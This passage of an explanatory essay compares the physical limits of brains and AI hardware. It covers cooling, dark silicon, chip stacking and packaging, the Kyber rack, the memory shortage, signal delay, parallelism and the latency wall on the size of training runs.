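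This fits the hypothesis, but a larger brain also needs more drainage, so the veins could be a result of brain growth. Physiology also gives reason to doubt the hypothesis. *Cerebral oxygenation and hyperthermia* calls heat loss through blood flow "arguably the only avenue" for cooling the brain, and in Karbowski's model the direct cooling effect of the scalp reaches only about 0.4 centimeters inward. But the model doesn't fully test Falk's idea, because it assumes that all incoming blood is at core body temperature, and Falk's veins would matter only if they brought in cooler blood. Heat seems unlikely to have stopped brain growth, though it may have made large brains more dangerous in hot places.

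### Would a much smaller brain boil?

The same question also arises in reverse. If machines could pack a brain's worth of computing into a much smaller space, would heat stop them? In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that the brain is probably 10 times wider than its synapses and wiring strictly require, and at most 100 times. Cannell suggests that cooling is part of the reason, and supports this with the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which gives the temperature of an object that sheds heat only by radiating it:

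$$T = \left(\frac{\text{power}}{\text{area} \times \sigma}\right)^{1/4}$$

T is in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The essay assumes 10 watts over 0.01 square meters and calculates a temperature that would boil blood if nothing cooled the brain. Making the brain 10 times narrower cuts the area to a hundredth, which, because of the fourth root, multiplies the temperature by 3.16, to about 1,180 kelvins. At 100 times narrower, it would be about 3,750 kelvins.

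One error is the area. A square 10 centimeters on a side has an area of 0.01 square meters, but a sphere with the brain's volume has about six times that. With the larger area and the full 20 watts, the formula gives about 5 °C in empty space, or about 67 °C in a room at 20 °C, because the walls radiate heat back. Even with this correction, the shrunken brain would reach about 600 °C.

Critics make a more basic objection, which is that brains and chips don't cool themselves by radiation. They touch a cooler fluid, and what matters then is how well heat travels to that fluid. For a sphere cooled only at its surface, the center is hotter than the surface by

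$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{8\pi k r}$$

where r is the radius and k is how well the material conducts heat. Brain tissue has a k of about 0.5 watts per meter per degree. A full-sized brain without internal blood flow would be about 23 °C hotter at its center than at its surface, and a brain one-tenth as wide would be about 230 °C hotter. But silicon conducts roughly 300 times as well. A silicon sphere of that small size, at the same 20 watts, would be less than 1 °C hotter in the middle. Half a milliliter of water a second could carry its heat away.

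The formula also helps with a second disagreement. The critics argue that shrinking a brain shortens its wires and so reduces its power. If all the power went into wiring, P would fall in proportion to r, and the temperature difference wouldn't change. But Cannell counts the energy used at synapses separately, and that energy doesn't fall as the wires get shorter. So a smaller brain would run hotter, but by less than a calculation that assumes constant power suggests.

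A living brain couldn't shrink this way. To stay at the same temperature while using the same power, it would need nine times its own volume of blood to flow through it every second, whereas a brain now takes nearly two minutes to receive one volume. But this limit comes from blood and tissue, and the essay gives no reason to think it applies to a machine with better materials and a cold plate.

### Dark silicon

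Chips do have a heat problem of their own, and it comes from shrinking. The power of a switching circuit is proportional to

$$C \times V^2 \times f$$

where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes to switch at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. For decades, each new generation made transistors about 30 percent narrower, so twice as many fit on a chip. Capacitance and voltage fell to 0.7 of their old values and frequency rose by 1.4. The power per transistor therefore halved, since 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 is about 0.5, and the whole chip ran no hotter than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

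Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses about as much power as its larger predecessor, and there are twice as many of them in the same area. To limit the heat, the chip can run them more slowly or leave some switched off. The part that has to stay off is called dark silicon.

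Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, forecast how severe this problem would become. They collected data on 152 real processors, projected the best designs through five generations of smaller transistors, and searched for the fastest chip that would fit a fixed area and power budget. The power budget is a heat limit, because it is the most power a chip can use without its transistors getting too hot. They forecast that 21 percent of a chip would be dark, or powered off, by 2012, and more than half by the generation they expected in 2024. By then, ordinary parallel programs would run only 7.9 times faster, compared with 32 times if speed had doubled every generation.

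The paper's table shows why. In the optimistic scenario, a transistor in the last generation uses 12% as much power as one in the first, but 32 times as many fit on the chip. Running them all at full speed would take 32 × 0.12, or 3.8 times the power budget, so three-quarters of the chip would have to stay dark. The paper's forecast is milder because designers can choose slower or simpler cores.

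Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) disputed this forecast within months in a report called *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. The forecasters also recognize, in their later article *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, that a chip can have more cores if the cores are slower or less busy.

AI chips mostly avoided the forecast by changing the job. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had modeled processors that run any program, while a neural network mainly needs matrix multiplication. A circuit that does only this spends less energy on fetching instructions and moving numbers around. Nvidia's specifications for one Rubin GPU show how much this helps:

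| Kind of arithmetic | Trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, general-purpose circuits | 130 |
| Shortened 32-bit numbers, matrix circuits | 2,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, matrix circuits | 4,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, matrix circuits | 17,500 |
| 4-bit numbers, matrix circuits (training) | 35,000 |

The matrix circuits account for much of the first jump, a factor of 15, and shorter numbers account for most of the rest. The general-purpose circuits can sit nearly idle while the matrix circuits are busy, so some dark silicon does no harm. But as Dettmers would point out, designers can't repeat these gains.

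The industry also gave up the fixed power budget. The most powerful chip used to fit the forecast's performance curve was rated at 130 watts, and a Rubin GPU is rated at almost 18 times that. Liquid cooling makes this possible, so the industry dealt with dark silicon partly by paying for more electricity and better cooling.

### More GPUs than the site can run at once

A data center can have the same problem as a chip. Owners used to reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum, although racks seldom do so all at once. Nvidia sells DSX MaxLPS, which tracks actual use and moves spare power to the racks that need it. Nvidia says this allows up to 40 percent more GPUs within the same site power limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) reports the company's example of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt facility.

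Those GPUs would fill about 556 racks. At 227 kilowatts each, the racks would draw 126 megawatts, so they can't all run at full power at once. If Nvidia's 40 percent figure applies to this example, the usual method would allow about 28,600 GPUs. Their 397 racks would draw at most 90 megawatts, leaving 10 megawatts for cooling and everything else.

So at least a fifth of the installed capacity has to stay unused at any moment, much like dark silicon, but for a different reason. On a chip, heat has to escape from a particular square centimeter, and cooler areas elsewhere don't help much. The site is limited by its electricity supply, which software can send wherever it is useful and the owner can increase by paying for a larger connection. The site also loses less than a fifth of its work, because a GPU that runs a little slower can use a lower voltage, and power falls with the square of the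 voltage.

The 40 percent is a best case. It requires a building designed for 45 °C coolant, and Nvidia says training leaves less spare power than inference does. Tom's Hardware also infers that the performance figures for the 100-megawatt example are estimates, not measurements. Still, the scheme probably allows more computing within the same power limit by using electricity that would otherwise go unused.

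### Why chips are flat and brains are not

Stacking chips makes heat harder to manage. Stacking is attractive because it shortens the distance between a processor and its memory, and a brain is also built in three dimensions, with synapses throughout its volume. But ten layers of processors, each producing 140 watts per square centimeter, would have to release 1,400 watts through each square centimeter of the top surface.

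Even a single processor is hard to cool when memory is stacked on top of it. Today's accelerators put the memory beside the GPU. Researchers at imec, a Belgian chip research center, simulated putting four stacks of twelve memory layers each on top of the GPU instead. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports that the peak temperature more than doubled, because the GPU's heat had to pass through the memory to reach the coolant. The memory is also more sensitive to heat than the processor. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) lists the memory layers and the bonds between them among the main thermal bottlenecks.

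Imec got the temperature back down by merging memory stacks, cooling the package from both sides and running the GPU more slowly. Halving the clock speed alone lowered the peak from 120 °C to below 100 °C, the target for the memory, but made each training step 28 percent slower.

In a follow-up, *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026) stood the memory layers on edge, like books on a shelf, with slabs of a heat-conducting material between them. Heat can then travel straight up through the slabs instead of crossing one memory layer after another. All the figures below come from simulations. The two studies use different power maps, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

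| Arrangement | Study | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Memory beside the GPU | Silicon Semiconductor | 69.1 °C |
| Memory on top, no other changes | Silicon Semiconductor | 141.7 °C |
| Memory on top, with all the fixes | Silicon Semiconductor | 70.8 °C |
| Memory lying flat over the whole GPU | Chen and colleagues | 121.7 °C |
| On edge, silicon slabs, same capacity | Chen and colleagues | 103.4 °C |
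| On edge, copper slabs, 337 gigabytes | Chen and colleagues | 100.2 °C |
| On edge, copper slabs, 674 gigabytes | Chen and colleagues | 118.7 °C |
| On edge, diamond slabs, 337 gigabytes | Chen and colleagues | 86.9 °C |

Stack height was the main limit, and better slabs changed temperatures by tens of degrees. The benefit of extra memory didn't justify the heat it added. When the team simulated training a 32-billion-parameter model, the smallest upright stack, with 202 gigabytes, was about as fast as the larger ones because the GPU's arithmetic had become the bottleneck.

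Cooling a stack of chips depends on more than replacing silicon with diamond. *Resolving the Thermal Labyrinth inside 3D-IC Stacks* (2026) measured how well heat moves through the layers of a real stack and used the results in a simulation. In the simulation, replacing silicon with diamond lowered the peak temperature, but so did better conduction in the thin layers of wiring and bonding next to the transistors. Further improvements to those thin layers helped less and less because the other layers and the cooling at the boundary became the limit.

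A brain can be a solid block because its tissue gives off little heat and blood reaches nearly all of it. Engineers already stack memory, which gives off less heat than logic because it uses much less power. A block of processors as thick as a brain would need either circuits that give off far less heat or coolant channels running through the silicon like blood vessels.

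## Physical size: skull and birth canal, memory and server rack

A baby's skull can expand as the brain grows because it consists of separate plates of bone joined by flexible seams, and the brain pushes the plates apart. The birth canal is a stricter limit because the whole head has to fit through it. Humans get around this by doing most of their brain growth after birth, so a newborn's brain takes up at most about 400 cm³. Hofman and Yudkowsky both doubt that the pelvis kept the human brain from getting larger.

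An artificial network sits inside nested containers: the chip, the package that joins chips to memory, the rack and the building. Each has a maximum size at any given time. When a network outgrows one, developers split it across several.

### Chips and packages

A lithography machine makes a chip by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, and an ordinary chip has to fit inside that area. This limit resembles the birth canal because it constrains the chip only while the factory is making it. The newest machines are more expensive and print finer detail, but they cover only half as much area per exposure.

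Cerebras, a Californian company, avoids the limit by not cutting up the wafer. It prints many exposures side by side, adds wires across the gaps between them and sells the result as a single chip of 46,225 square millimeters, 54 times the usual maximum. If we assume an average of one defect per 10 square centimeters, an ordinary chip of the maximum size has a 42 percent chance of having none, while the Cerebras chip has a chance of about 1 in 10²⁰. The company therefore builds in spare processing cores and routes data around the faulty ones. The 2024 version has 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer itself. Llama 3's 70 billion parameters would fit at 4 bits each, but at 16 bits they would need four wafers.

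Most chipmakers instead put several ordinary chips side by side in one package. A Rubin GPU contains two large chips and eight stacks of HBM. Nvidia also planned and publicly showed a Rubin Ultra with four large chips and a terabyte of memory, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Demos Rubin Ultra Tray With 1TB HBM4E*. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia has canceled this version and kept one with two chips and roughly half the real-world performance, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. It isn't clear whether the larger package was too hard to make.

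There are two main ways to split a network that doesn't fit in one package. The developer can give each GPU some of the layers, so that the GPUs work one after another, or divide every layer, so that all the GPUs work on each layer at once. Dividing every layer is faster for a single user, but the GPUs have to combine their partial results before they can go on. In Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, they would do this about 160 times for every token, or about 8,000 times a second at 50 tokens per second.

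### The Kyber rack

So many exchanges are practical only if the GPUs are close together. At the speeds these links use, a signal in a copper wire fades within a meter or two, and optical links cost more. Nvidia's current rack connects 72 GPUs with copper, and each GPU can exchange nearly ten times as much data inside the rack as it can with other racks. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* describes Kyber, the planned successor, as a cabinet of 144 GPUs that behave like one giant computer. (On its blog, Nvidia once gave the number as 576. The figures match if the larger one counts each of the four chips in the canceled package.)

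Kyber depends on a large circuit board, the midplane, between the trays of GPUs and the trays of switches that pass data among the GPUs. The GPU trays and switch trays meet the board at right angles to each other, so every GPU tray crosses every switch tray and can connect to it directly. According to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese news report, connecting the trays with copper cables instead would take more than 20,000 cables, add at least 30 percent to the weight and badly weaken the signals. The manufacturer makes the midplane's 78 layers of wiring by pressing three 26-layer boards together. The lines are at most 25 micrometers wide, about a third of the width of a human hair.

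In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that this board was still too hard to manufacture and that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028. According to The Decoder, the difficulty is making the board without defects. Wafer-sized chips are hard to make for the same reason.

*PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay and said its plans had not changed. In November the company still intended to release Rubin Ultra in 2027, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). That plan doesn't show that the rack is on time, because Rubin Ultra is a chip that Nvidia could sell in the older racks. Suppliers in Taiwan said a late rack was unlikely to change the chip schedule, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026).

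For now, customers buy the 72-GPU rack. Nvidia had considered placing two racks back to back to connect 144 GPUs with copper links, but The Next Web reports that cloud companies objected to the "odd design and heavy operational burden" and Nvidia dropped the idea. Optical links can also join several racks. After Nvidia's conference in March, SemiAnalysis (2026) described two such systems, which, judging by their names, have 576 and 1,152 GPUs. By July it expected the smaller one to be late or available only in small numbers, which could let AMD or Google offer larger linked systems first.

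Sales have not suffered. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's new Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter. Kerravala adds that the large cloud companies got them into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. In *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*, Dotson (2026) quotes an Nvidia manager who thinks the real bottleneck is how fast the world can build and install such systems.

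A network that outgrows the rack can still run, because the developer can put some of its layers on a second rack. The first rack then has to send the second only the output of its last layer. If that output is 16,000 two-byte numbers, the link between the racks carries 32 kilobytes per token, which an ordinary network link can easily handle, though with some added delay. So the rack limits how many GPUs can work together at the highest speed, but it doesn't limit the size of the network.

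Floor space is even less of a limit. About 5,500 Rubin racks would use all of Colossus 2's 1,246 MW. At 3 square meters each, including aisles, they would cover 16,500 square meters, a little more than two soccer fields. That much land is much easier to find than a gigawatt of power. If a training run needs more than one site can supply, the developer can link several sites.

### How many synapses fit in a rack?

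Nvidia's specifications give each Rubin GPU 288 gigabytes of HBM. A parameter stored in 4 bits takes up half a byte, so one rack can hold

$$\frac{72 \times 288 \times 10^9\ \text{bytes}}{0.5\ \text{bytes per parameter}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{13}\ \text{parameters}$$

or about 41 trillion. For the brain, the lower estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses and about 5 bits for each give

$$\frac{10^{14} \times 5\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}} = 62.5\ \text{terabytes}$$

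which would fill about three racks. The upper estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses would fill 30. This compares storage only, since a synapse is not a parameter.

The table extends the calculation to the other containers. The last column shows how many times each could hold 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits.

| Container | Fast memory | Parameters at 4 bits | Sets of 10¹⁴ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras wafer (2024) | 44 GB | 88 billion | 0.0007 |
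| One Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 576 billion | 0.005 |
| Rubin rack, 72 GPUs | 20.7 TB | 41 trillion | 0.33 |
| Kyber rack with two-chip packages, if their memory is also halved | 72 TB | 144 trillion | 1.2 |
| Kyber rack with the canceled four-chip packages | 144 TB | 288 trillion | 2.3 |
| Site with Colossus 2's power, filled with Rubin racks | 114,000 TB | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1,800 |

Colossus 2's computers use as much power as 62 million brains, but even using the lower synapse count, a site of that size would hold the synapses of only about 1,800 brains. The brain is also far more compact. Three racks take up about 4,500 liters, over 3,000 times the volume of a brain.

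Cheaper storage can be just as compact as a brain. Three large hard disks could hold 62.5 terabytes in about 1.2 liters. But reading it all at a typical 250 megabytes per second per disk would take almost a day, so a conventional network stored on them would generate about one token a day. An H200 can read its entire memory in 0.03 seconds. The shortage of space is therefore in the fast memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A brain doesn't have to fetch its connections from elsewhere, because the synapses that store them also use them.

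Even one rack can hold a larger network than anyone could soon train under the compute-optimal rule. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 41 trillion parameters would need about 830 trillion tokens of text and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP of training. That would take Colossus 2 three years at full capacity, at its August 2026 speed. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size would need less computation.

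### The memory shortage

Each rack needs 20.7 terabytes of HBM, and memory is scarce. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, summarizes a December forecast from the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers, and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. HBM, a stacked form of DRAM, is the most constrained kind of memory according to IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), which adds that the shortage directly affects the supply and price of AI systems.

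Phone buyers pay for much of this. DRAM prices rose 47 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026). IDC expects phone makers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, about 314 million fewer than in 2025. If those 314 million phones would have each contained 8 gigabytes of DRAM, and a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much silicon (Micron's estimate for an earlier generation), the freed silicon could supply about 40,000 Rubin racks a year. They would draw 9 gigawatts, as much as seven sites the size of Colossus 2.

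For the industry as a whole, the memory supply is close to fixed through 2027 because new factories take years to build. IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, and AI and server customers will probably get the new capacity first. A single AI company can still get more memory by outbidding phone makers. A person can't buy more brain volume, and one person's synapses don't take space from anyone else's.

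Some of the scarcity is deliberate, according to IDC, which describes the big memory producers as restraining output and letting prices reflect the shortage after earlier booms ended in oversupply. If so, high enough prices might lead one of them to expand sooner. But IDC (2025) had already warned that the shift of silicon from consumer devices to AI could be permanent. Developers can also use less memory by storing parameters in fewer bits, though Dettmers thinks this can't reduce it much further.

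### Why a model has no birth canal

A trained model is a file, so its owner can split it into thousands of parts, send each to a different GPU and run the model without ever having all of it in one place. The mother's pelvis limits how large a baby's head can be at birth, but the speed of a data connection affects only how long a model takes to move. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would carry 62.5 terabytes in under an hour and a half, and one a tenth as fast would take about 14 hours.

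A network also needs the most space during training, whereas a human brain does most of its growing after birth. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, because it also stores the latest correction and running averages of past ones. A finished parameter stored at 4 bits needs one thirty-second of that. The 41-trillion-parameter network that fits in a single rack would therefore need at least 32 racks during training, a small fraction of the number at the largest sites.

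## Distance and delay: nerve fibers and the links between chips

A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, according to Scientific American. An animal with a larger brain can speed its signals up by growing thicker nerve fibers, but these take space and energy. The same article puts the price of 40 percent more speed at twice the width and twice the energy. At that rate, a brain twice as wide, with eight times the volume, would need fibers four times as thick to keep its delays the same. Each fiber would also be twice as long, so it would take up 32 times the space. (Fibers with a fatty insulating layer do better, because their speed rises roughly in proportion to their width, but a larger brain also has more neurons to connect.)

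The long fibers make up the brain's white matter, while the cell bodies and most of the synapses are in the gray matter. In 2000 the neuroscientists Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared the volumes of the two across dozens of mammals and found that white matter grows as about the 1.23 power of gray matter. A brain with ten times the gray matter therefore has about 17 times the white matter.

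Even so, fibers don't thicken enough to keep delays constant as brains grow. Karbowski told Scientific American that if the bundle of fibers between the two hemispheres did thicken that much, it would push the hemispheres so far apart that the gain in speed would disappear. Large brains instead send fewer messages over long distances. They group neurons with similar jobs into modules, with many connections inside each module and few between them. In 1994 James Ringo and colleagues proposed that delays led the left and right hemispheres to take on different jobs, since a task that needs many quick exchanges goes faster if one hemisphere does it alone. This is hard to prove, because a brain that was only short of space for wiring would also benefit from specialization.

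Primates have another way to keep distances short. Neurons in large primate brains are barely larger than those in small ones, so they stay tightly packed. According to a calculation in Scientific American, a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

### Bostrom's dwarf planet

Bostrom used signal delay to work out how much larger than a brain a machine could be. He required that a message be able to travel between any two parts of the system and back within 10 milliseconds. The fastest nerve fibers conduct at about 120 meters per second, so a signal covers 0.6 meters in the 5 milliseconds it has each way. A sphere 0.6 meters across has a volume of

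$$\frac{\pi}{6} \times (0.6\ \text{m})^3 \approx 0.11\ \text{m}^3$$

which is Bostrom's figure. It is more than 80 times the volume of a human brain, so this limit didn't stop ours from growing. But most fibers are slower. If they all conducted at 10 meters per second, the largest brain that passed the test would be 5 centimeters across, much smaller than a human one.

Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic meters for an electronic system, about the size of a dwarf planet. But the speed he quotes, 300,000 kilometers per second for light in empty space, would allow a sphere 1,500 kilometers across, with a volume of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic meters. His smaller figure corresponds to about 70 percent of that speed, which is roughly the speed of light in an optical fiber. With either figure, the machine could have more than 10¹⁸ times the volume of the largest permissible brain.

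The calculation allows time for one round trip, but training a large network takes billions of exchanges, and most can't start until the previous one has finished.

### Four ways to divide a training run

In each training step, the training program makes one forward and one backward pass through the network's layers with a batch of text, often several million tokens, and then adjusts every parameter. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to spread this work over many chips.

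| Method | What each group of chips gets | What the groups exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the network and a share of the batch | Corrections to every parameter | Once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of the last layer in the group | Whenever a token moves to the next group |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
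| Expert parallelism | Some of the sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens sent to those sub-networks, and the results | In every layer |

By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, slicing every layer of an 80-layer network eight ways moves 160 times as much data between chips as dividing the stack of layers into eight groups.

Pipeline parallelism moves little data, but it can leave chips idle. If a whole batch goes through eight groups of layers in turn, only one group is working at any moment. Developers avoid most of this idle time by cutting the batch into pieces and sending them through one after another, as on an assembly line. With 32 pieces, each group is idle for 7/39 of the time, or 18 percent. Newer schedules can eliminate nearly all of the idle time.

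A large training run combines several methods. Training for Falcon-180B, a language model from the United Arab Emirates, split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and each layer another 8 ways, so it used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Combining the methods reduces communication because the number of chips is the product of the three numbers, while the communication overhead is closer to a sum.

### Where efficiency falls

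Every further division makes the pieces smaller and less efficient to process. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes about d³ multiplications but only about 3d² reads and writes. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. With 8-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100, the matrices need about 900 rows to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Below that size, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory, which is the kind of waste Dettmers has in mind.

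Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that tries every way of dividing a training run and picks the fastest. They assumed that the run must finish within three months, since developers rarely want to train for much longer, and that the network follows the compute-optimal rule. For H100s in the usual 2024 arrangement, groups of eight with slower links between groups, efficiency begins to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For the older A100, the fall begins slightly later, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because arithmetic sped up more than memory and links did between the A100 and the H100.

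This is a priced limit. A developer can pass it by buying more chips and accepting that each one does less useful work.

### The latency wall

Adding chips stops helping once delay takes up all the available time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives this limit, the latency wall, from three facts.

1. Steps have to follow one another, because each starts from the parameters that the last one produced. With N parameters, 20 tokens per parameter and B tokens in a batch, training takes 20N/B steps.
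2. Layers have to follow one another too. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two stages on the way back, so a network with n layers goes through 4n stages in every step.
3. Each stage takes at least some minimum time t, however many chips share it.

If the whole run has to fit into a time T, then

$$\frac{20N}{B} \times 4n \times t \le T \qquad \text{and so} \qquad N \le \frac{T \times B}{80 \times n \times t}$$

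The article uses three months for T, a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds for t. In measurements by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a single matrix multiplication on an A100 took at least about 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices were. The rest of t allows for delays in the links between chips. With these values, the largest possible neural network has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each and about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in total.

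By comparison, a network of 1 trillion parameters, also with 120 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, needs 20 trillion tokens and therefore 5 million steps. If training lasts three months, each step can take 1.6 seconds, about 370 times the minimum, so delay hardly matters.

The estimate is rough, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that it could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. A network with twice the parameters also needs twice the text, so the computation at the wall depends on the square of each quantity in the formula. Doubling the batch or the length of the run raises the wall fourfold, and cutting the delay to a tenth raises it a hundredfold. The estimate also leaves out broken chips, which would slow a real run.

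A shortage of electricity would probably stop a developer before delay does. Doing 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations per second, more than 1,100 times what Colossus 2 could do in August 2026. At that site's efficiency, the chips would draw about 1,100 gigawatts, two and a half times the US electricity supply. But chips keep getting more efficient, while according to Epoch AI, delay has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. The limit from delay could therefore matter more in the 2030s than it does now.

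### How large can a batch be?

Doubling the batch would halve the number of training steps needed if each step then made twice as much progress. Whether it does depends on how noisy the estimate behind each step is. The training program uses a batch of text as a sample to estimate which way to shift each parameter, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. But the improvement shrinks as the batch grows, just as a pollster who has already asked 100,000 people learns little by asking another 100,000.

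Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018:

$$\text{improvement per step} = \frac{\text{largest possible improvement}}{1 + B_{\text{crit}}/B}$$

The critical batch size, B<sub>crit</sub>, is the size at which a step achieves half of the largest possible improvement. With a batch one-tenth as large, a step achieves 9 percent, and doubling the batch nearly doubles that, to 17 percent. At ten times the critical size, a step achieves 91 percent, and doubling the batch raises that only to 95 percent while doubling the arithmetic.

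The height of the latency wall depends mostly on how fast the critical batch size grows as networks get larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume slow growth, in which ten times the parameters and ten times the text allow a batch about 2.2 times as large. They also assume that larger networks have more layers, which roughly cancels out the gain from larger batches.

Some later work is more optimistic. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the critical batch size grows as about the 0.47 power of the number of training tokens, so ten times as much text allows a batch about three times as large. Several papers rely on this rule, including *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which used it to choose batches for runs of up to 152 billion tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of steps needed at a given batch size depends on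 the amount of text and hardly at all on the size of the network.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size directly during training. It starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, in much the same way for networks of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers therefore started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. Their 1-billion-parameter network ended up slightly better than the original version with 43 percent fewer steps. If the same saving were possible at the largest scale, the latency wall would rise about threefold.

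Nobody has tested these rules near the wall. A run at that scale would use about 8 quadrillion tokens, roughly 50,000 times as many as the 152-billion-token run.

The table shows how large a three-month run could be with each possible improvement before efficiency fell. All the figures are for conventional networks on H100s.

| Change | Efficient up to about |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
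| Nvidia's fastest links between all the chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Batches that grow as the 0.47 power of the text | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Batches that grow as fast as the Chinese company DeepSeek reported | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Better hardware helps most when delay and bandwidth improve together. Larger batches help more, without new hardware. With DeepSeek's rule, the latency wall could rise to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. A developer could also build wider networks with fewer layers, but researchers know little about how much capability that would sacrifice. Training on less text would also take fewer steps, but it uses computation less efficiently.

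Spending more money can't move the latency wall, but better training methods could move it a long way.

### The largest runs of 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, at a single site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for that run. This is about 1/20 of the compute at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall, and 1/20,000 of the latency wall. Before Astra, the largest run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

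Anthropic has mostly used far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that McCandlish, now the company's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" still allows the very largest models to have used more.

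Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. From 10²⁷ FLOP, that pace would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the middle of 2028 and the latency wall around the end of 2032. In 2024, Epoch expected runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years. But the largest known run then was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 400-fold increase takes 3.7 years at fivefold annual growth, so growth has not slowed by much, if at all.

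The sites will be ready slightly earlier. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as a comparison in The Decoder implies, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

Efficiency may not fall at that point, because the links have improved. Nvidia's current racks connect 72 GPUs at full speed, up from eight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that the best links on sale in 2024 would allow efficient runs of up to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At 2024 rental prices, a run that large would have cost over a trillion dollars.

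### Training on a dwarf planet

The formula for the latency wall also gives a fairer test of Bostrom's machine. The middle column of the table gives the largest machine that could work if each of the 480 stages in a training step needed one round trip across the whole machine, signals traveled through optical fiber, and nothing else took any time.

| Time per exchange | Width of the machine | Largest network it could train in three months |
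|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,050 kilometers | 330 billion parameters |
| 9 microseconds | 950 meters | 400 trillion parameters |
| 0.9 microseconds | 95 meters | 4,000 trillion parameters |

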